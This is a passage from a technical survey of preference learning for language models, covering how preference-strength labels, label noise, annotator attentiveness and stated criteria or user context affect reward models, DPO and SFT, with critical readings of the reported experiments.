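Simple judgments of strength worked about as well as exact scores. The intervals for the random version and the score-gap margins overlap on the UltraRM win rate and barely separate on AlpacaEval 2. UltraRM's developers trained it on UltraFeedback, so it is not an independent judge. When GPT-4.1-mini made the strength judgments for 5,000 preferences, the random version again had the highest UltraRM win rate, 62.2 ± 1.8. The weighted loss had the highest accuracy (64.0%) and the lowest win rate (50.7 ±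 1.8).

The researchers then reversed some of the strength labels without changing the preferences. Random reversals reduced win rates but slightly increased the balanced version's accuracy, so its high accuracy does not depend on correct strength labels. In another test, they made errors more likely when two preferences were similar in strength. At the noisiest setting, a strength label was only 56% likely to be correct even when the two score gaps differed by 4 points. The win rates there were still 56% for the balanced version and 59% for the random one, compared with 56% for both at the least noisy setting.

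Chittepu and colleagues interpret this result as robustness to annotation errors. It could also mean that much of the gain comes from having any margin, since a fixed margin reached 54.9% without any information about strength. They describe a version of the loss for reward models but tested only DPO.

### A separate β for each pair

*SP2DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses strength to set β for each pair instead of adding a margin. Three language models estimate, from 0 to 1, how large the gap between the responses is and how confident they are that the label is right. The product of the gap and the confidence sets β on a scale from 0.03 to 0.3. For example, a gap of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.5 give a product of 0.4 and a β of about 0.14.

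The authors describe a larger β as a stronger update, although a larger β usually holds the model closer to its reference. Both descriptions can be right at different stages of training. Let Δ be how much the chosen response's log-probability has gained on the rejected one's since training began. The size of the push on Δ is

β · σ(−βΔ)

At the start, this is 0.15 for a β of 0.3 and 0.015 for a β of 0.03, so the pair with the larger β gets ten times the push. But its push fades sooner as Δ grows. The two are equal when Δ reaches about 10, and after that the pair with the smaller β gets the larger push. A smaller β requires a larger Δ for the same score lead, so if training is long enough, the pairs that the annotating models considered unimportant or doubtful could change the model most. Multiplying the loss by a weight, unlike changing β, does not change the Δ needed for a given lead.

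He and colleagues trained four models on 59,960 UltraFeedback pairs. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Model | Before DPO | Random β per pair | Best single β | β from all annotators | Best annotated version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4.8 | 6.0 | 7.5 | 6.8 | 7.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 39.0 | 39.4 | 41.1 | 41.0 | 42.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 13.7 | – | 32.6 | – | 31.2 |
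| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.7 | 32.0 | 34.8 | 34.2 | 34.2 |

The best annotated version beat the best single β on two of the four models, but He and colleagues chose that version from many combinations of annotator and prompt, using scores on the same benchmark. They chose the single β from only three values. The version that combines all the annotators avoids most of this selection, and it scored slightly lower than the single β on all three models where they report it. None of these figures has an error range.

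That version beat random values of β by 0.8 to 2.2 points. But its average β may have been different, so the gain may not come from matching β to the right pairs. Shuffling the annotated values among the pairs would have been a better control. The method applies only to DPO, since the reward-model loss has no β.

### What random label errors should do

Take context 1 from the earlier 70/30 example, where annotators prefer A to B 90% of the time, and suppose someone reverses a random share ε of the labels. A now wins (1 − ε) × 0.9 + ε × 0.1 of them. Under the same ideal conditions as in that example, the best solutions are:

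| Labels reversed | 0% | 20% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's share of labels, and of SFT output | 90% | 74% | 58% | 50% |
| Reward gap, A minus B | 2.2 | 1.05 | 0.32 | 0 |
| DPO odds for A, β = 0.1 | 3.5 billion to 1 | 35,000 to 1 | 25 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

Response A keeps the higher reward until half the labels are wrong. Accuracy depends only on which response has the higher reward, so it could remain perfect while the reward gap shrinks by 85%. Real datasets are finite, and a model can also memorise individual labelling errors. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, point out that the usual loss gives the most weight to pairs the model ranks opposite to their labels, which often include mislabelled ones.

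They propose the same correction for reward models and DPO. With Δ now standing for the lead of the chosen response's score, their loss is, apart from a constant,

−log [ (1 − ε) · σ(Δ) + ε · σ(−Δ) ]

The formula adds the chance of a reversed label to the model's prediction, so the model can fit the errors without shrinking its score gaps. But the analysis assumes that everyone would agree on every pair if there were no errors. If people are split 70 to 30 and a developer sets ε to 0.3, the corrected loss treats all the minority labels as errors and trains the model to prefer the majority's response as strongly as possible. That would be a serious problem for pooled labels, where the minority may come from another context.

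### Response curves for reward models and DPO

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, reversed up to half of the labels in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data and trained two reward models. The average score gap fell by half when 16.3 ± 0.4% of labels were reversed for the 86-million-parameter model, and when 32.6 ± 3.2% were reversed for the 2-billion-parameter model. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points with 10% of labels reversed, and the smaller model was still above 61% accurate with 30% reversed. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) also found that accuracy held up until 30–40% of labels were wrong.

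*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found an earlier decline with Llama-3.1-8B trained on strength labels. Replacing a quarter of the labels with random ones lowered RewardBench accuracy from 84.3% to 80.4%. Replacing half lowered it to 75.7%, and replacing all lowered it to 53.2%. A random label has the right direction about half the time, so these replacements reversed roughly 12%, 25% and 50% of the labels. Systematic shifts in the strength scale did less damage, leaving accuracy between 80.8% and 84.6%.

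For DPO, *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) measured how often Pythia-2.8B ranked HH pairs correctly, and *TUR-DPO* (2026) measured win rates on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics.

| DPO measure | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, random errors (*Learning Where It Matters*) | 63.3 | 62.3 | 62.9 | 58.5 | 57.0 |
| Accuracy, errors depend on length (*Learning Where It Matters*) | 63.3 | 51.7 | 54.3 | 54.3 | 52.0 |
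| Win rate, random errors (*TUR-DPO*) | 58.7 | 56.2 | 47.6 | 42.1 | – |

Random label errors thus have a similar effect on the accuracy of DPO and reward models, which falls little when 10% of labels are wrong but clearly by 30%. The win rate fell sooner, by 11 points when 20% of labels were wrong. The two measures come from different models and tasks, but one would expect this pattern if the score gap shrinks before the ranking changes.

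Wu found a comparable loss in best-of-N sampling, where the benefit of choosing among 64 responses shrank as label errors increased and disappeared when half the labels were wrong. The reward models trained on the corrupted labels still gave their chosen responses ever higher scores as N grew. Wu evaluated those responses with the reward model trained on the original labels, so the result measures agreement with that model rather than quality as people would judge it.

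Label errors improved a reward model's calibration in one study and worsened DPO's in another. Expected calibration error is the average difference between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, reversing 30% of UltraFeedback labels reduced the reward model's calibration error from 0.183 to 0.086, probably because the model had been overconfident. In *TUR-DPO*, the same share of label errors raised DPO's calibration error on GSM8K from 0.101 to 0.162.

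### Errors that follow a pattern

Label errors that depended on length were much more harmful than random ones. In *Learning Where It Matters*, 10% length-dependent errors took DPO's accuracy close to chance, while 40% random errors left it at 57.0%. Random errors partly cancel out across similar pairs, but length-dependent errors teach the model a rule about length. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) also studied errors that depend on the pair and found that DPO and SimPO, a variant without a reference model, were the most sensitive of the methods it compared.

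For reward models, Wu reversed 30% of labels either on the pairs with the largest score gaps or on those with the smallest. Errors on the small-gap pairs nearly destroyed the signal, while errors on the large-gap pairs left it largely intact. By contrast, in an earlier experiment in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), reversing the weakest 20% of preferences improved the reward model, perhaps because many of those labels were wrong to begin with.

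A reward model can favour long responses even when its labels carry no information. In Wu's data, the correlation between reward and response length was 0.16 with the original labels and 0.39 with half of them reversed, although Wu appears to use a different correlation measure for each figure. Labels reversed half the time cannot systematically favour long responses, so a reward model's preference for long answers does not prove that its annotators preferred them.

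Asking annotators to review their choices may not reveal errors. Wu showed 50 people responses they had rejected as if they had chosen them, and they did not notice the switch in 91% of 200 trials.

### Estimating how attentive a user is

Chatbot companies sometimes show users two answers and ask which they prefer. Users know what they wanted, but some click without reading. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, estimate how carefully each user chooses by pairing answers from two models, one known to be stronger than the other. A user who reads the answers should prefer the stronger model's answer more often than one who clicks at random.

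Let μ be the chance that an attentive user prefers the stronger model's answer, and η a user's attentiveness from 0 to 1. Then

P(user picks the stronger model) = 1/2 + η · (μ − 1/2)

If μ is 0.74, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model about 37 times in 50, and a careless one about 25 times. These counts typically vary by three or four, so 50 labels are usually enough to tell the two users apart. If the models are equally good, both users would pick each model about 25 times, and the method could not distinguish the users.

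Users' choices determine only the product of η and μ − 1/2. A fully attentive user (η = 1) with μ = 0.6 and a user with η = 0.2 and μ = 1 both pick the stronger model 60% of the time. Cai and Li therefore estimate μ separately, from a few dozen expert labels. Their algorithm starts with a guess at how attentiveness varies across users, works out which levels of attentiveness best fit each user's choices, updates the guess and repeats. If μ is the same for everyone, an error in it matters less to a developer who only needs to rank users and drop the least attentive.

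The experiment simulated 400 users with 50 labels each and used a reward model to make the attentive choices. Qwen2.5-7B was then trained with DPO, either on all the labels or only on those from the 80% of users who seemed most attentive. The table gives win rates against the model before DPO.

| Models that wrote the answers | μ | All users | Estimated most attentive | True attentiveness known |
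|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B and Qwen 0.5B | 0.98 | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B and Llama 8B | 0.74 | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B and itself | 0.5 | 59% | 59% | 67% |

Filtering did not help in the last row, where the choices contained no information about attentiveness, so the gains in the other rows do not come from simply using less data. Those gains are surprisingly large, however. Average attentiveness was 0.75, so about 12.5% of labels were wrong, and removing the least attentive fifth of users would reduce that only to 9.7%, even with perfect knowledge of who they were. Cai and Li give no error ranges for the six-point gain from filtering, and they tested only DPO.

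All the simulated attentive users also shared the preferences of one reward model. A real user who carefully chooses the weaker model's answers, perhaps because they are shorter, would look inattentive, and the filter would remove a consistent minority preference as if it were noise.

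## Experiments on reward models given conditional labels

A reward model that receives the context along with the responses can learn a consistent minority preference instead of treating it as noise. Pitis and colleagues tested how well models do this on their RPR datasets. They added the context to the prompt, had each model score the two responses, and counted how often the labelled winner scored higher. Without the context, a model scores the labelled winner higher about 50% of the time.

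### Learning to apply a stated criterion

Pitis and colleagues started from a reward model based on Mistral 7B that other researchers had trained on ordinary preference data. They fine-tuned it on 10,167 RPR pairs with a criterion, the same number with a scenario, and 13,333 UltraFeedback pairs with a generic context such as "Overall quality". A scenario describes the user's situation and implies the criterion without stating it. They also fine-tuned the same model on other mixtures of conditional data. The table gives accuracy with the context, and an asterisk marks tests whose training set was part of the mixture.

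| Model | RPR criteria | RPR scenarios | Multifaceted Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B reward model before fine-tuning | 86.7% | 74.9% | 67.9% |
| Fine-tuned on RPR and UltraFeedback | 98.5%* | 96.2%* | 78.7% |
| Fine-tuned on Preference Collection | 90.8% | 79.8% | 64.1% |
| Fine-tuned on Preference Collection, Multifaceted Collection and UltraFeedback | 93.1% | 86.1% | 84.7%* |
| Fine-tuned on all four | 98.3%* | 96.2%* | 86.3%* |
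| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 92.5% | 81.1% | 68.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1% | 74.8% | 64.0% |

The 7B model could already apply most criteria before training on any RPR data. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy to that of the researchers, who agreed with 97% of the criterion labels and 95% of the scenario labels in samples of 100. However, the training and test pairs were made the same way. GPT-4 Turbo wrote two criteria for a prompt and then a response to suit each, so a model can often succeed by matching words in the criterion to words in the response. A response-only baseline would not reveal this shortcut, because it scores 50% on these data whether or not the shortcut works.

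Multifaceted Bench is a more independent test. Its creators wrote several system prompts for the same user request, each with its own response. Pitis and colleagues paired these responses and counted the one written for the given system prompt as the winner. Fine-tuning on RPR raised accuracy on the 918 pairs by 10.8 points, to 78.7%. The same training raised the accuracy of a smaller model, based on Gemma 2B, from 59.7% to 68.1%. Pitis and colleagues do not report how often people agree with these labels, so some of the remaining errors may come from the labels rather than the models.

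Fine-tuning on Preference Collection made the 7B model worse on Multifaceted Bench, although all 40,000 training pairs came with a criterion. The criterion in that dataset rarely decides which response wins. On the matching test set, the model before fine-tuning scored 89.4% without the criterion and 91.5% with it, so a model can fit such labels without using the criterion. The mixtures also differ in size and in how their builders wrote the responses, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the criteria. Still, the comparison suggests that attaching criteria to preference pairs does little unless some of the criteria change which response wins.

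### Criteria that ask for bad responses

Pitis and colleagues also tested two criteria that should override a model's usual judgement. Under the nonsense criterion, responses should be nonsensical and ratings should be random. Under the negative criterion, responses should be bad examples and poor responses should be rated higher. They added each criterion to existing preference pairs and measured how often models agreed with the original labels. A model that follows the nonsense criterion should agree 50% of the time, and one that follows the negative criterion should agree much less often.

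| Model | Arena, no criterion | Arena, nonsense | Arena, negative | Preference Bench, nonsense | Preference Bench, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM 13B | 77.1% | 71.8% | 71.9% | 59.7% | 46.7% |
| 7B model before fine-tuning | 77.6% | 66.7% | 64.8% | 80.8% | 50.5% |
| 7B model fine-tuned on RPR | 77.2% | 53.5% | 51.8% | 54.2% | 29.3% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 77.8% | 45.2% | 35.2% | 28.9% | 30.8% |
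| GPT-4 Turbo | 72.0% | 49.8% | 39.3% | 49.3% | 30.9% |

On Chatbot Arena votes, the negative criterion hardly affected UltraRM, but it lowered the fine-tuned model's score from 77.2% to 51.8%. Reversing every ranking would have lowered that score to 22.8%, so 51.8% is what one would expect if the model had reversed just under half of them. By the same estimate, the model reversed about a quarter before fine-tuning. A model that scores 98.5% on ordinary criteria can therefore still disregard an unusual one. One likely reason is that the RPR data contain only reasonable criteria and good responses, so training never rewarded a bad response.

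The nonsense criterion is harder to interpret because its two halves conflict. A model that follows the request for nonsense will prefer the less sensible response and score below 50%, as Llama 3 70B Instruct did on Preference Bench. GPT-4 Turbo may have scored near 50% because it gave both responses the same rating and the researchers broke ties at random.

### Criteria written after the vote

In the RPR data, the criterion comes first and determines the label, but real votes usually come without a criterion, so someone has to reconstruct it. Pitis and colleagues took 1,000 votes from Chatbot Arena and had GPT-4 write a criterion for each vote using two methods. In the first, GPT-4 saw both responses in random order, decided which was better, and wrote a criterion that would lead another judge to the same decision. In the second, GPT-4 also saw which response the user had preferred and wrote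 the criterion the user had probably applied.

The fine-tuned model correctly predicted 77.2% of the votes when given no criterion, 78.1% when given criteria written without knowledge of the vote, and 90.9% when given criteria written from the vote. The 0.9-point difference between the first two scores is smaller than the standard error of a single score (about 1.3 points).

The 90.9% figure does not establish that people's votes become predictable once their reasons are known, because GPT-4 wrote each criterion from the same vote that the reward model then had to predict. Suppose a user clicks on the shorter of two answers by accident. GPT-4 is told that the shorter answer won, so it might write that the response should explain the topic in a few plain sentences, and the reward model would then choose the shorter answer. If the user had clicked on the longer answer, GPT-4 would have written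 a criterion that favours length. The criterion reveals the vote to the reward model whether or not it describes the user's reason. This is label leakage, and it resembles the extreme case of the context decomposition, where the context identifies the preferred response.

Some of the criteria may well describe the users' real reasons, but the accuracy figure cannot distinguish these from the leak. Pitis and colleagues acknowledge that the criteria contain privileged information. Models that were better at applying criteria also gained more from this information. Accuracy rose to 85.9% for the 7B model before fine-tuning and to 90.9% after.

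Criteria that GPT-4 writes without seeing the vote do not leak the vote, but they still convey GPT-4's own judgment of which response is better. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy rose from 72.0% to 77.1% with these criteria. They may have helped because GPT-4 wrote them after comparing the two responses directly, while GPT-4 Turbo scored each response separately.

A milder form of the problem affects the contexts that Pitis and colleagues wrote to fit the subsets of RewardBench, where the fine-tuned model rose from 83.8% to 87.1%. The context asks for a refusal in a subset of requests that a model should refuse, and for a helpful response in a companion subset of requests that it should answer. Part of the test is recognising which kind of request it is, and the context reveals this.

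One can avoid the leak by inferring the context from some of a person's votes and testing it on that person's other votes. Pitis and colleagues did this with five invented users, each described in a one-paragraph profile. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the RPR test set as each user would. It then inferred a new profile from a few of each user's labels on other prompts, and the fine-tuned reward model used the inferred profile to predict the test labels.

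| Information about the user | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 52.8% |
| Profile inferred from 2 labels | 63.7% |
| Profile inferred from 8 labels | 69.6% |
| Profile inferred from 32 labels | 76.2% |
| Original profile | 80.3% |

The profiles helped most with the two users whose tastes conflicted with the model's defaults. Accuracy for these users rose from 31.3% and 37.0% without a profile to about 76% for both with profiles inferred from 32 labels. For another user, it rose only from 53.0% to 60.5%. These gains are better evidence for the value of context than the 90.9%, because an inferred profile cannot repeat the answer to a test question. But GPT-4 Turbo generated the users, labels and inferred profiles, and real people are probably less consistent.

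### Reversing a user's past choices

A simpler approach puts the user's earlier choices directly into the prompt, without a profile. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, used this approach to train personalised reward models based on Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. With each new pair, the model received four earlier pairs labelled with the user's choices.

The experiments used three datasets of simulated users. In UF-P-2, one type of user prefers the response with the higher helpfulness rating in UltraFeedback, and the other type prefers the one with the higher honesty rating. UF-P-4 adds users who choose by the ratings for instruction-following or truthfulness. In PersonalLLM, each user's preferences come from a different weighting of ten existing reward models.

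Wang and colleagues then ran a test in which they reversed labels in the user's history and left all the text unchanged. They kept a reversal only if the altered history fitted at least one possible user and every such user would prefer the other response in the new pair. A model that interpreted the history correctly should therefore change its prediction every time. Among predictions that had been correct, the models changed only 14% on average.

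Wang and colleagues state in the appendix that they reversed selected pairs, not necessarily all four, but they do not give the number. Their rule requires the new history to fit some user. UF-P-2 has only two types of user, so the reversed pairs must be exactly those on which the two types disagree. That could be all four pairs or just one, and a single changed label might easily have little effect on a model. The 86% therefore does not measure what happens when a user's whole history is reversed.

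The models did use the history in some way. On UF-P-2, adding the history raised the Qwen model's training accuracy from 48.4% to 97.1% and the Llama model's from 49.6% to 99.8%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models relied on other cues in the history, such as which questions the user had asked, and did not connect each label with its response.

The test accuracies suggest that the models memorised their training examples. On new UF-P-2 pairs, the Qwen model scored 53.3% and the Llama model 51.9%. The researchers drew every history from the same pool of 100 pairs, so only the labels, not the questions or responses, could reveal the type of user. But there are 3.9 million ways to choose four pairs from 100, and only 7,516 training examples, so almost every example had its own combination. A model could learn which answer went with each combination, but this would not help it with new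 examples.

The models' accuracy on UF-P-2 was close to chance, which also affects how to interpret the label-flip test. A model that ignored the history would be right about half the time and would never change its prediction. Most of the correct predictions that entered the test were therefore probably lucky. The result is good evidence that these small models had not learned users' preferences from their choices, but weaker evidence about models that do predict such preferences well.

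Telling the Qwen model to pay attention to the labels, in both training and testing, did not reliably help. On UF-P-2, the share of changed predictions rose from 6.8% to 9.0%, but on UF-P-4 it fell from 20.8% to 8.2% and accuracy fell by 1.7 points.

### Putting past choices into the weights

Wang and colleagues' remedy removes the history from the prompt and uses it to adjust some of the model's weights for each user. Let k⁺ and k⁻ be the model's internal summaries of the chosen and rejected responses in an earlier pair, and let W be a weight matrix in the network. Each earlier pair changes the matrix by

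W ← W + η · v (k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ

where η is a step size and v is a vector derived from the layer that produces the reward. For a new response with summary k, the change in the layer's output is proportional to (k⁺ − k⁻) · k. The score should therefore rise if the new response resembles what the user chose and fall if it resembles what the user rejected. The resemblance term has the same form as the side effects of a DPO update on responses outside the pair.

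Reversing a label swaps k⁺ and k⁻, which reverses the sign of the update. With this method, 77.8% of initially correct predictions changed in the label-flip test. Not all of them should change, because the history can have a smaller effect than the model's initial preference. Suppose one response scores M higher than another before the model sees any history, and the user's choices add Δ to this lead. Reversing the whole history changes the lead from M + Δ to M − Δ. If M is 0.5 and Δ is 1, the lead goes from 1.5 to −0.5 and the prediction changes. If M is 2 instead, the lead goes from 3 to 1 and the prediction stays the same.

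The method itself sets the direction of the labels, so the high flip rate is partly guaranteed. Accuracy on new pairs is a stricter test of whether the update is useful. The table gives results for the Qwen model.

| Use of the user's history | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9% | 58.4% | 48.8% |
| Earlier choices in the prompt | 53.3% | 60.5% | 51.1% |
| User-specific parameters, fine-tuned on the choices | 69.6% | 59.4% | 58.2% |
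| Wang and colleagues' weight update | 75.4% | 64.0% | 61.3% |

The weight update did best on all three datasets. Accuracy on UF-P-2 fell to 50.1% when the researchers replaced the preference-based update with one designed for predicting text, so adjusting weights at test time was not enough alone. Compared with using no history, the preference-based update improved accuracy by 25.5 points on UF-P-2 but only 5.6 on UF-P-4, where the model has to distinguish among four types of user from four choices.

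### When the criterion conflicts with the model's default

In *Omni-Reward*, Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested how well reward models judge responses by stated criteria, with responses in text, images, video, audio and 3D. Three annotators wrote the criteria and judged which response met each one better. The researchers discarded 23% of the items because the criterion was too vague or too specific, and another 15% because the annotators disagreed. The resulting benchmark contains 3,725 labelled pairs.

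To test whether models applied the criteria, Jin and colleagues first asked each model for its preference without a criterion. They called an item "invariant" if this default preference agreed with the label under the criterion, and "shifted" if it did not. With the criterion present, accuracy was lower on shifted items than on invariant ones, by 26.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 18.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

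A model that always kept its default preference would get every invariant item right and every shifted item wrong. The two models were far from this extreme, so they applied the criterion in many of the conflicts. The drop may overstate how often they failed to apply it. The shifted group contains every item the model got wrong without a criterion, including those it misjudged because it misread an image or missed an error, and a criterion won't necessarily correct such mistakes. RPR avoids this problem by testing the same two responses under opposite criteria, although its criteria come from GPT-4 Turbo rather than people. Both models in this comparison date from 2024, and newer ones may handle conflicts better.

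Jin and colleagues also trained a reward model, based on MiniCPM-o-2.6, with and without conditional data. The full training set contained 248,000 ordinary preference pairs and 69,000 pairs for which GPT-4o had written a criterion that favoured one of the responses. The table gives accuracy on items without ties.

| Training data | Text | Image understanding | Image generation | Average of nine tasks |
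|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 62.3% | 61.4% | 68.0% | 65.9% |
| Ordinary pairs and pairs with criteria | 85.8% | 72.8% | 67.1% | 73.7% |

The pairs with criteria added 23.5 points on text but did not help with image generation, although 17,000 of them were about generated images. This complements the Preference Collection result. Even a large set of ordinary comparisons may not teach a model to follow a criterion, and conditional data can make a large difference. The experiment had no control that added the same number of ordinary pairs instead, so part of the gain could come from the extra data, though that seems unlikely to explain all 23.5 points on text.

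### Predicting a range of scores

All these methods need a record of the context. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning for cases where the context is missing. It predicts a distribution of scores for each response, which should be wide if people or labelling standards differ on that response.

One version describes the distribution by an average μ and a standard deviation s. The predicted chance that the chosen response wins is

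P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = Φ( (μ⁺ − μ⁻) / √(s⁺² + s⁻²) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the averages differ by 2 and both standard deviations are 1, the chosen response wins 92% of the time. If both standard deviations are 3, it wins 68% of the time. Training adjusts the averages and standard deviations to make the observed labels as probable as possible. A categorical version instead divides the probability among a fixed set of evenly spaced scores.

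To measure hidden context across a dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues compare the variation between responses with the variation within each response's distribution:

r² = Var(μ) / [ Var(μ) + E(s²) ]

A value near 1 means the responses account for most of the variation in scores. A low value suggests that something missing from the data affects the labels.

The method was tested on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, with models trained on helpfulness labels, harmlessness labels or both. With the normal distribution, r² was 0.89 for helpfulness, 0.77 for harmlessness and 0.53 for the combined labels. The categorical version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. In both versions r² was lowest for the combined labels, so the method detected the mixture of standards without information about which standard applied to each label. But r² was 0.53 both for the combined labels in the normal version and for harmlessness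 alone in the categorical version, so no fixed threshold can identify hidden context.

A low r² does not show the cause either. Random labelling errors also make outcomes less predictable and can widen the distributions. The cause matters because a developer would want to discard careless labels but keep those that reflect a different standard.

The method can also miss a conflict. If every pair has one label in each direction, as in RPR without its contexts, equal averages give a predicted preference of 50% whatever the standard deviations are, so the labels don't show how wide the distributions should be. To estimate the spread of a disputed response, the method needs other comparisons in which that response clearly wins or loses.

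The predicted range can still be useful when a mistake would be serious. Siththaranjan and colleagues ranked responses by the 1st percentile of their distributions, which is μ − 2.33s for a normal distribution. Suppose a harmful but detailed answer has an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5, while a refusal has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The harmful answer has the higher average, but its 1st percentile is −1.5 and the refusal's is 0.3, so the cautious ranking puts the refusal first.

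They tested this on jailbreak prompts, each with one safe response and one harmful response. The table shows how often the reward model preferred the harmful response and how accurately it judged helpfulness on ordinary prompts.

| Reward model | Labels | Preferred harmful response | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
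| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution, average | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, 1st percentile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, average | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, 1st percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

With the cautious ranking, the categorical version preferred harmful responses just over half as often as the ordinary model, but lost 2 points of helpfulness accuracy. Without that ranking, the distributional models preferred harmful responses more often than the ordinary model did, so the benefit comes from using the low end of the range rather than from predicting a distribution. These experiments tested only the reward models, and they do not show how a chatbot trained with those models would respond to a jailbreak.

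Caution is a sensible response to a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, but it is less suitable for differences in taste. A distribution can show that users disagree about a response but, as Kobalczyk and colleagues point out, not how a particular user would value it. In their simulation, where two groups of users chose between numbers, the distributional model found the range in which the groups disagreed but could not adapt to either group.

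Their own model converts each chosen and rejected pair from some of the user's earlier choices into a list of numbers, then averages these lists into a description of the user. It was 80.0% accurate with one earlier choice and 88.2% accurate with three. In this simulation, a random pair has an even chance of revealing which group the user belongs to, so an ideal learner would reach 87.5% after one choice and 96.9% after three. The model learned to use the choices, but it needed about three to match an ideal learner with one. Wang and colleagues tested three other methods that compress a user's choices into a list of numbers, using the Qwen model and real text from UF-P-2, and none scored above 53%.

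## Experiments on SFT and DPO with conditional labels

A reward model only has to choose between finished texts, but a language model has to write one that suits the context. Both SFT and DPO can include the context in the prompt, which lets the ideal model in the 70/30 example answer differently in each context. To test whether a real model benefits, researchers have to train it twice on the same responses, once with the context and once without. Several SFT experiments make this comparison, but the DPO experiments on system messages and on misleading hints do not.

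### Several system messages for one instruction

Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization*, built the Multifaceted Collection, which Pitis and colleagues later used to train reward models. They took 65,653 user instructions from existing datasets. For each instruction, GPT-4 Turbo devised three sets of preferences about style, background knowledge, informativeness and harmlessness, and turned each set into a system message. For example, one system message for a request to write a Python function comparing the lengths of two strings specifies code that the reader can use immediately and more than one way to solve the problem. GPT-4 Turbo then wrote a response to suit each system message, about 197,000 in all.

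To make preference pairs, Lee and colleagues picked one of the three system messages for each instruction. The response written for that message became the chosen one, and a response written for one of the other two became the rejected one. The same model wrote both, so they should differ mainly in how well they suit the message. If the pick was random, each response was equally likely to be chosen, and the labels could not be predicted better than chance without the system message. But each instruction has only one pair, so no label reverses under a second message, whereas every RPR label does.

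The researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B v0.2, a model without chat training, to produce Janus. They tested Janus on Multifaceted Bench, which has 921 combinations of instruction and system message. GPT-4 Turbo scored each response from 1 to 5 against criteria specific to the system message.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2, the developer's own chat version | 3.93 |
| SFT on one response per instruction | 4.14 |
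| SFT on all three responses (Janus) | 4.17 |
| ORPO, which combines SFT with a preference loss | 4.18 |
| SFT on one response, then DPO | 4.24 |
| SFT on one response, best of 64 | 4.28 |
| SFT on one response, then DPO, best of 64 | 4.31 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 4.35 |

DPO improved the one-response model by 0.10 points, while SFT on all three responses improved it by only 0.03. The larger SFT run included all the text in the pairs, so the model seems to have learned more from comparing responses than from copying extra ones. Using a reward model trained on the same pairs to pick the best of 64 responses added 0.14 points before DPO and 0.07 after it. Lee and colleagues did not try a reward model that ignored the system message. Such a model might also have raised the scores by picking better-written answers.

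Human judges also favoured Janus. They rated its response at least as good as that of Mistral 7B Instruct in 75.2% of comparisons, GPT-3.5 Turbo in 72.4% and GPT-4 in 66.4%.

### Training without the system messages

These results don't show whether the system messages helped, because GPT-4 Turbo's responses alone could have improved the model. Lee and colleagues therefore compared four versions of the SFT data. Two contained generally helpful responses that GPT-4 Turbo wrote under default messages such as "You are a helpful assistant," and the other two contained the tailored responses. The last column gives scores out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness.

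| System message in training | Responses | Multifaceted Bench | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Generally helpful | 3.88 | 7.41 |
| Default | Generally helpful | 3.87 | 7.53 |
| None | Tailored | 4.01 | 7.61 |
| Tailored | Tailored | 4.17 | 7.74 |

The last two rows compare the same responses with and without their system messages. The messages added 0.16 points, slightly more than the 0.13 gained by replacing generally helpful responses with tailored ones. Even without the messages, SFT benefits from the tailored responses because each is a competent answer for the model to copy.

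The model trained without messages was tested with them, so the unfamiliar format could explain part of its lower score. Training with default messages made the format familiar but did not help, which is evidence against this explanation. A better control would pair each tailored message with the wrong response, so that the model is trained on equally varied messages that do not describe the text after them.

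A second experiment casts more doubt on the benchmark. When Lee and colleagues removed the system messages at test time, Janus's score fell only slightly, so responses written without any knowledge of the user's preferences did almost as well on criteria meant to test those preferences. Much of the score must therefore reflect general quality, though the researchers take the small drop as a sign of robustness. The judge, GPT-4 Turbo, also wrote the system messages, the reference answers and Janus's training responses, so it may have favoured Janus for resembling its own writing. Human annotators found that 23.7% of the reference answers followed the instruction but not the system message, and the researchers removed only the 24 worst items.

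Lee and colleagues also measured how much a model's responses to the same instruction overlapped when the system message changed, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average overlap was 0.23 for Janus, 0.26 for Mistral 7B Instruct and 0.28 for GPT-4 Turbo. Janus's responses varied most, but overlap doesn't measure whether the changes followed the system messages. GPT-4 Turbo's responses varied least, although it had the highest score of the three.

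The reward models that Pitis and colleagues later trained give firmer evidence that a model can learn the conditions in these data for scoring responses, though not for writing them. Neither group trained a DPO model or a reward model on these pairs with the system messages removed.

### Ratings as conditions

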